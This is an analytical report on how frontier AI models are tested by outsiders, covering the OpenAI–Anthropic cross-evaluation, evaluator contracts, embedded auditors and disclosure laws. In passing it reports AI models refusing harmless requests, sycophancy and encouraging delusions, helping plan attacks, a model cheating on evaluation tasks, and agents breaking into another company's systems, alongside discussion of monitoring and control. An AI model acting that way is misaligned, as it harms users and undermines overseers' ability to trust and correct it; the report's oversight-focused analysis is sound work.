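Outsiders still do only a minority of the testing that system cards report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that the developers had run 68% of them. Outsiders ran at most about 166, or roughly two per card. The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from the companies whose models they help to test.

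Terms for outside evaluators vary. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls evaluators under contract to the developer "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for independent ones. OpenAI uses "third-party assessors" for the organisations it pays.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of its in-house safety tests on the other's public models. They published separate reports on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included for comparison.

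In Anthropic's main test, a version of Claude Opus 4 that complies with any request played the user, inventing scenarios from 250 starting prompts and talking to each model. The ordinary Opus 4 then scored the conversations. The misuse scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 messages and another 250 of 80 messages. Each company had relaxed some of its API filters for the other, so the models were tested without some of the safeguards in ChatGPT and Claude.

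Anthropic's staff found that o3 often behaved at least as well as their own models, though it refused harmless requests more often. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events, when a standing instruction encouraged them to cooperate. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. The worst form, encouraging a user's apparent delusions, was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4. VentureBeat, summarising both companies' reports, wrote that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks.

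A rival has the expertise to test a model properly and is independent in that it doesn't need the other company's fees. But it sells a competing product, so it may want the other company's models to look bad. Here the testing was mutual, which could have made each company more lenient. Anthropic knew that OpenAI was about to publish a report on Claude, and the companies exchanged results before release to reduce misunderstandings. A rival could therefore be too harsh or too lenient, and it is hard to tell which from its report.

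The easiest findings to believe are those that went against Anthropic's interest, such as its praise for o3 and its criticism of Opus 4. Its criticism of GPT-4o deserves more checking. Anthropic had already used the same auditing tool on Claude 4 for its system card, which gave it a chance to fix the problems the tool found. Opus 4 also graded its own conversations. It normally wasn't told which model's conversation it was grading, but Weilnhammer and colleagues later found that models tend to grade their own replies leniently.

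The report's opening summary says that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, aligned as well as Anthropic's models or better, but the main text groups o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as "worse on many axes". Someone who read only the summary would think too well of o4-mini.

Users learned little about updates from the exercise. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, 20 days before the reports came out, and the exercise didn't include it or any later version. Bowman and colleagues also warn that their absolute scores aren't meaningful, because the scores depend on which behaviours the starting prompts happened to probe. Still, a rival could run a fixed set of prompts on each new public model within days of its release, if the developer's terms of service allowed it.

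### What OpenAI's outside testers agree to

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with outside testers and includes parts of their contracts. Some testers evaluate a model with their own methods, some review OpenAI's methods, and others are specialists in a field who try the model and answer a survey about it. For GPT-5, outsiders tested skills such as working alone on long tasks, deceiving people, planning laboratory work and hacking.

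Conversations with people in distress weren't on that list. OpenAI mentions its Global Physician Network separately, as an advisory group. The clinicians who rated the October 2025 update came from that network.

Testers generally get the model that OpenAI intends to release. Where OpenAI thinks a test requires it, they also get access to the model's written reasoning or to versions with fewer safeguards. A result for an early version may not hold for the one that users get. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 had received both early versions and the final candidates for launch.

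OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. Paying the same whatever the results removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but an evaluator, paid or unpaid, may still hope to be invited to test the next model.

The right to publish is weaker than the payment terms. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One contract excerpt requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication and lists no grounds on which it may refuse. The full contracts might contain limits that the excerpts don't show. In practice OpenAI has approved several detailed reports, including METR's on GPT-5. (METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own.)

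The same excerpt treats anything learned from an unreleased model as confidential, and counts a model as unreleased if it isn't public on the date the tester wants to publish. If an outsider working under this contract had found GPT-6.1 Astra to be deceptive, they would still need permission to describe the finding today, because OpenAI cancelled that model's launch. A tester who found a fault in an early version of a released model would also need permission. Another, less restrictive excerpt allows academic publication of results from publicly available versions, and most of its confidentiality duties end after two years.

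There is no registry for these tests like the one for drug trials. If OpenAI withheld approval for a tester's report, the public might therefore never learn that the test took place, especially since a clause in one of the excerpts makes the contract's own terms confidential.

### Rushed tests and conflicts of interest

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI to examine Astra over five business days before its release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four business days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published around the end of September 2026. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

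SecureBio disclosed its four-day deadline under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The standard includes questions about test conditions and the evaluator's conflicts of interest, and says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Disclosure didn't give SecureBio more time, but it lets readers take the deadline into account. A dangerous ability found in four days is still a valid finding, but testers who find nothing may have run out of time.

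Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A company can pass over an evaluator that insists on 20 days of access and choose one that accepts five. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

An evaluator can have conflicts of interest without taking a fee. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. But it disclosed that this benefit and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and, discussing friendships more openly than most medical papers do, that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff.

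Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, pointed out that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Banning every personal connection would leave very few qualified testers, so disclosure and cooling-off periods are more realistic.

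### Standards for access and reporting

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 covers audits limited in time, and AAL-4 requires continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Four days with Astra would be near the bottom of this scale. A published level would help readers who now see only the words "external testing" in a system card, but they would still need to know what the auditor had examined, because a thorough audit of a model's hacking ability can't confirm a claim about its replies to suicidal users.

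Other proposals concern the written report. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' background, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. A more specialised standard, STREAM, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to examine what three especially detailed reports included and omitted. The reports were on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

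STREAM wouldn't apply to OpenAI's October mental health scores, but a similar checklist could require the details OpenAI left out, such as how often the automated grader agreed with clinicians.

In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI also asks them to report how they checked for misleading results, and it cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 to show why this matters. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

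The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendencies, as opposed to its abilities and safeguards. Its advice is therefore least complete for tendencies such as sycophancy and encouraging delusions, the kind of behaviour that OpenAI's October update was meant to change.

### Do companies act on the findings?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined whether developers had responded to outside evaluations. Its four researchers collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. They classed 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

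They then looked for company responses to 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, and found no specific and proportionate response on the public record for 154 of them (86%). A response counted only if the company had documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. OpenAI's reply to CCDH that it had already replaced the tested version wouldn't have met that definition.

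The 86% may include flaws that developers fixed without an announcement, either because a description would help attackers or because their own staff had found the flaw first, so it is not the share of warnings that companies ignored. It does show that outsiders can seldom confirm that a test led to a fix. Governments responded even less forcefully. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

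OpenAI has shown that a developer can respond publicly to outside reviewers. Before releasing its downloadable gpt-oss models, it asked outsiders to review its method for estimating the worst harm someone could do by retraining the models. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access close to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that outsiders who can only send prompts to a model can't judge how the company monitors and controls its use. Someone on site can follow up a surprise, question the staff responsible and examine sensitive records without taking them out of the building. (Stephen Casper, one of the researchers on the Belfer study, is a co-author.)

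For a version comparison, an embedded evaluator could do what outsiders can't, which is look up which tests the developer ran but didn't report, check the automated grader's mistakes and see failure rates in real use.

Charnock and colleagues accept that embedding evaluators has drawbacks for the developer. Visitors may see trade secrets or uncover something legally embarrassing, and staff have to spend time helping them. The paper suggests vetting evaluators, separating them from unrelated work and agreeing in advance on narrow grounds for removing material from reports. The concern for the public is that people who share a company's offices, and depend on its goodwill to stay there, may become reluctant to criticise it.

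Two short trials came first. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to watch its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days on site but couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

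#### Promises and the White House accord

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. That phrase alone doesn't specify how much the auditor may see or who controls the report.

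Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also has an arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

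Four weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be big enough to pass that test. But a firm can have a lot to lose from a client's bad publicity without depending on that client, so a rule against dependence is too weak.

#### METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI

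The October announcement also brought METR into Anthropic on much stronger terms. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The information on METR comes from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The information on Apollo comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

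| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people. Amodei had promised an ongoing arrangement. | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice |
| Withheld information | Narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable |
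| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Only employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can remove narrow categories of information. METR can object in public. | Apollo publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can restrict the evidence that Apollo prints. |

Anthropic gives some evaluators less freedom than METR. Those in the lowest of its three tiers, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, which evaluators in the middle tier don't need.

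Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's account of the terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer told Apollo that managers had dropped a test from a system card because the new model had failed it. If no document recorded the reason and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but conversations may be the only evidence of why some results weren't published.

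In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), critics said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agreed that the programme fell short of the promise but was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners.

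The other three assessments differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and plans to test the company's monitoring separately. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

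Even when an evaluator has good access, the public may have to take its findings on trust. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company had given METR internal data and interviews with staff, in a project separate from the embedded one. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, praised METR's independence but admitted, "We redacted a lot," according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. That may be true, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment for whatever they can't check.

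Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic itself, rather than a regulator, invited METR. Nothing in the published terms gives METR a regulator's power to order a change.

### Would a routine update get an outside test?

Developers mostly invite outsiders to examine severe risks in new flagship models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to check claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluation reports for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released that November, but none for ChatGPT's October update or GPT-5.1 Instant. METR tests how well models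 work on their own, so reports on those two wouldn't have told readers much about mental health. Brundage and colleagues note that companies often update their systems without giving third parties access.

METR periodically reviews whole companies, which avoids the need to test every release. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which confidential facts it could publish. A review like this might reveal a careless release process, but it wouldn't show that a particular chat model had become worse at handling emotional reliance, because the default chat model may not be the most capable one.

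The embedded programmes come closer, but their stated focus is still mainly on models that deceive, escape control or misbehave inside the company. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents and model alignment. Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to developer-run evaluations, since it involves checking whether OpenAI's own tests measure what they should. A similar review of the mental health tests could have checked how selection affected the rise from 27% to 92%.

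Time is another obstacle. The October version of GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default for 40 days before GPT-5.1 arrived. AEF-1's 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, would have taken up most of that time. No evaluator could repeat a full study for every update at that pace, and a developer would be right to fix a serious fault without waiting a month.

A version comparison could be much smaller. An evaluator could write a set of conversations once, keep it secret from the developer and run both the old and new models on it before each change of default model. With an automated grader, that might take a few days, and clinicians could check a sample of the grades afterwards. The evaluator would need advance notice of updates, access to both versions and the right to publish both scores whatever the result. METR's terms at Anthropic already seem to allow most of this. But its six people also have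 to watch for much graver dangers, and they may reasonably decide that how a chatbot treats people seeking help is a lower priority.

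## What disclosure laws require when a model is updated

If OpenAI released its October 2025 update or GPT-5.1 in December 2026, no AI law in the United States or the European Union would clearly require it to publish how well the new model handled users in distress. Three US states have passed laws on frontier models (the largest general-purpose models), but the test results developers must summarise concern catastrophes such as biological attacks. EU rules require far more detail, but most of it goes to a regulator. Advertising law requires evidence for safety claims a company makes to its customers, such as OpenAI's claim of a 65–80% improvement, but requires none if the company makes no claims.

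| Law | State in December 2026 | What the two updates would require | Who receives it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A report with summaries of catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-5.1. The same for the October update only if it counts as "substantially modified". | The public | Nobody before release. The attorney general can sue afterwards. |
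| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nothing yet, then much the same as in California | The public | A new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Nothing yet, then a similar report and a yearly audit | The public | An independent auditor |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing. SB 813 doesn't oblige developers to hire an assessor. | – | – |
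| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026. The Code is voluntary. | An assessment of large-scale risks, and a new report if the change undermines the old one | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The AI Office, and outside evaluators unless the model is exempt |
| FTC Act | In force | Evidence for any safety claim, before the company makes it | The FTC, if it asks | The FTC, after the claim |
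| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with yearly reports from July 2027 | A published protocol on suicide, if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot | The public, and later a state office | Courts, if an injured user sues |

### What California counts as a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI easily exceeds that revenue threshold, but it hasn't published how much computing power it used for GPT-5, so outsiders can't confirm that the law covers the model. The state must review these definitions by 1 January 2027 and, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*,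 must consider whether anyone besides the developer can verify that a model is covered.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The National Law Review lists this among the duties already in effect. Much of the report is basic information, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card containing this information is enough. The law doesn't require the developer to say how long the evaluators had, whether it paid them or whether they could publish, so a sentence or two about their involvement might be enough.

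The required summaries don't have to cover mental health tests because of how the law defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers only the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

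Suppose an update made a chatbot so much worse at responding to suicidal users that 60 people in different cities died over a year. The deaths would be separate incidents, so they wouldn't meet the definition. They would also be hard to fit into any of the three kinds of conduct. A lawyer might argue that encouraging suicide would be murder if a person did it, but California generally treats encouraging suicide as a separate crime.

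SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bans large developers from making them about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban covers only these two subjects, so it doesn't apply to OpenAI's October claim or its description of GPT-5.1's declines as a "slight regression". Even on these subjects, the law allows a false or misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

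The act's whistleblower protections have a similar gap. They cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. An employee who knew that managers had dropped a mental health test from a system card would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how much the law depends on the frameworks developers write for themselves. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, which the group said required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research.

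OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that the model couldn't, though OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating. OpenAI may have been right, but its defence relied on its own tests and its interpretation of a document it had written.

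### What "substantially modified" means

GPT-5.1 had its own name and launch, so it would probably count as a new model under SB 53. The October update is a harder case, because OpenAI retrained its default model and kept the name GPT-5. The update would need a report only if it produced a "substantially modified version". The California Legislature didn't define that phrase, but it requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require disclosure.

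OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, gives no test for when a model update requires a report in California. It does explain when OpenAI will update its EU reports, for example when further training materially changes a model's capabilities. The company might use the same standard in California, but readers can't tell from the framework whether the October update would have needed a report.

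What disclosure laws require for an update depends on which kind of change counts. The October update probably took little computing power and probably had little effect on the model's skill at hacking or biology. But it changed the model's behaviour a lot, as did the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had considered minor.

A developer could reasonably argue that, in a law about catastrophes, a modification is substantial only if it affects a catastrophic risk. Under that interpretation, neither update would have needed a report. Even under a broader interpretation, some changes might not count because they don't alter the trained model. For example, OpenAI can rewrite a model's standing instructions, change ChatGPT's filters or reroute sensitive conversations. Users may notice these changes as much as they would notice a new version.

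New York uses the same phrase. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, developers there must also decide when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". But IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act. The office might define the phrase to mean, for instance, any version that replaces a product's default model. That would cover the October update, but the safety summary would still only have to address catastrophic risks.

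### New York, Illinois and the new auditors

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, says that New York's governor signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026. The act copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and closely follows its transparency report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The mental health results would therefore be left out in New York for the same reason as in California.

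Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which rely on what developers report about themselves. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions a transparency report for new or substantially modified models, as well as requirements on auditors' access and on publishing audit results.

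A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than a particular release. Between October 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI went through four versions of its default chat model. An auditor who came a year after the October update would have found that version no longer in ChatGPT, but could still have read the records of how OpenAI tested it, possibly including tests that weren't reported in a system card. But an audit that covers only compliance with the act and the company's framework might not examine the mental health results, because OpenAI's framework doesn't cover them.

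California has taken a voluntary approach to auditing. CIO Dive reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which covers organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An organisation may charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending organisations, and must consider conflicts of interest as one of the grounds.

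These standards resemble those that OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily adopted for some outside evaluators, except that a public body would decide who meets them. But SB 813 states that no developer has to hire such an organisation, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary.

The law gives developers one incentive to have their systems audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company that expected lawsuits over suicides might therefore pay for an audit of how its model treats people in crisis, but it would also have a reason to choose the narrowest audit that would help it in court.

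### What the EU's regulator sees

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must evaluate their most capable general-purpose models for "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm to things such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the Code voluntary.

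A developer that follows the Code normally sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it puts a model on the market. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to release the model. It must also include all relevant test results, the scoring method, a comparison of scores across versions, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

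It is doubtful that the Code applies to OpenAI's mental health tests. If it did, officials could read some of the conversations behind the rise from 27% to 92%. The Code requires every developer to assess the same four systemic risks that OpenAI lists in its framework: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Developers must also look for other risks, taking past incidents into account. A regulator could argue that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users threatens public health if it makes psychosis worse, but OpenAI's framework doesn't treat this as a systemic risk. The nearest category is manipulation, which OpenAI describes as a matter of influence operations and elections. OpenAI also thinks that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

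The Code's rule on updates is stricter than SB 53's. A developer must revise its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable has been materially undermined. Further training can do this by changing the model's capabilities or "propensities" (how it tends to behave). If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the changed model. The rule could have applied to GPT-5.1's decline on emotional reliance, but only if OpenAI had identified emotional reliance as a systemic risk. The October update improved the scores on distress, so it would hardly have undermined an earlier case for safety.

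Developers must also send the AI Office a new report on their most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions, including one for a model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) haven't changed. OpenAI's framework has a looser exception, which requires no update if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". A model that had become much more flattering but no more capable would fit OpenAI's exception but not the Code's. OpenAI's document is only a public summary, so the full framework may match the Code more closely.

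The public sees much less, because developers must publish a summarised report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

The Code's rules on serious incidents cover harm to individual users. A developer must report to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model may have directly or indirectly led to someone's death, and within 15 days for serious harm to a person's mental or physical health. A single suicide could therefore require a report, even if the developer never had to submit the tests that might have predicted it.

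### The exemption for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The Code normally requires qualified outside evaluators to test a model for systemic risk before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions: the developer has shown that the model is what the Code calls "similarly safe or safer", or it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

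The developer compares the new model with a reference model that meets the Code's criteria. The comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It also requires detailed knowledge of the reference model, so a developer will usually choose one of its own earlier versions. The developer's own comparison can therefore determine whether outsiders test the new model.

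A model that qualifies for every relevant risk doesn't need outside testing before release. Its developer doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to it afterwards or send the AI Office updates every six months. Nor does the developer have to publish a summary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also notes.

The exemption makes sense for a small update. Having outside evaluators repeat weeks of biological tests because a chatbot had become gentler with distressed users would be a waste. The October update would probably qualify for the exemption. GPT-5.1 might too, if its dangerous capabilities were close to GPT-5's. Its worse mental health scores would not affect this unless they were relevant to a systemic risk.

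A test with too few prompts can make a less safe model look as safe as the one it replaces. Suppose the old model gives dangerous help on 2% of hacking prompts and the new one on 4%. With 200 prompts per version, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the difference only about a fifth of the time. With 1,100 prompts per version, it would do so about 80% of the time. A developer that hoped to avoid outside testing would therefore have a reason to run the smaller test and report no significant difference. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the developer to show that any decline in safety is smaller than a limit set in advance.

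Small declines might also add up. If each version could be one point worse than the last and still count as similar, the tenth update could be ten points worse than the original. Google's comparisons of each Gemini Flash model with its immediate predecessor have the same weakness. Comparing every version with a fixed reference model would solve the problem, provided the developer kept that model and retested it when the tests changed.

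The Code requires the developer to justify, in its Model Report, both its choice of reference model and its claim that the new model is similarly safe. The AI Office can reject a poor justification, but it may not receive the report until release day. By then, it is too late to arrange an outside test without withdrawing or restricting the model. The public might not learn that the developer used the exemption.

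Where the exemption doesn't apply, the Code gives outside evaluators who test a released model better terms than some of OpenAI's contracts. The developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, train its models on their tests without permission, or, except in unusual cases, delay publication for more than 30 business days. The OpenAI contract excerpt that requires written approval before publication has no time limit. The Code also makes outside testing the norm, while OpenAI says in its framework only that it "may" seek input from independent evaluators.

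### Safety claims made to consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices, whatever the product. Under a 1984 FTC policy, a company needs a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. For health and safety claims, the agency generally expects competent and reliable scientific evidence, meaning tests that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively. The company may run the tests itself and doesn't have to publish them.

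This rule fits OpenAI's October announcement better than any of the frontier-model laws do. If the FTC treated the blog post as marketing, OpenAI would have needed evidence for the 65–80% reduction by the day it posted the claim. It had offline tests, production estimates and clinicians' ratings, which is more than many advertisers have. But the FTC could demand unpublished details, such as the failure rates in real use and whether OpenAI had changed its detector between the two measurements. If a detector change caused most of the 65% fall, OpenAI would have a poor basis for its claim.

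The case against OpenAI's wording for GPT-5.1 would be weaker. OpenAI called the decline in performance on emotional reliance slight, although the failure rate had nearly quadrupled. The FTC would have to show that this description was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, and OpenAI could point out that the same document included the scores.

The FTC has acted against a company over a score from an unrepresentative test. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which advertised that its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the tool had been built for academic writing and that independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general text. Workado agreed to an order barring such claims without reliable evidence. A developer would run a similar risk if it presented a score of 92% on a selected test set as its model's success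 rate with ordinary users. OpenAI warned readers against interpreting its score that way.

The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, xAI and three other companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. A year later, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting a wider inquiry into AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Such inquiries can give officials internal test results that outsiders lack, but they don't require the companies to publish anything when they update a model.

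A rule against unsupported claims may encourage developers to disclose less. OpenAI exposed itself to FTC scrutiny by announcing a 65–80% improvement, but it would have had no number to substantiate if it had told users only that ChatGPT had been updated.

#### California's companion-chatbot law

SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, is the only one of these laws written with suicidal users in mind. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations and many people confide in it, so it plausibly qualifies, though OpenAI could dispute this.

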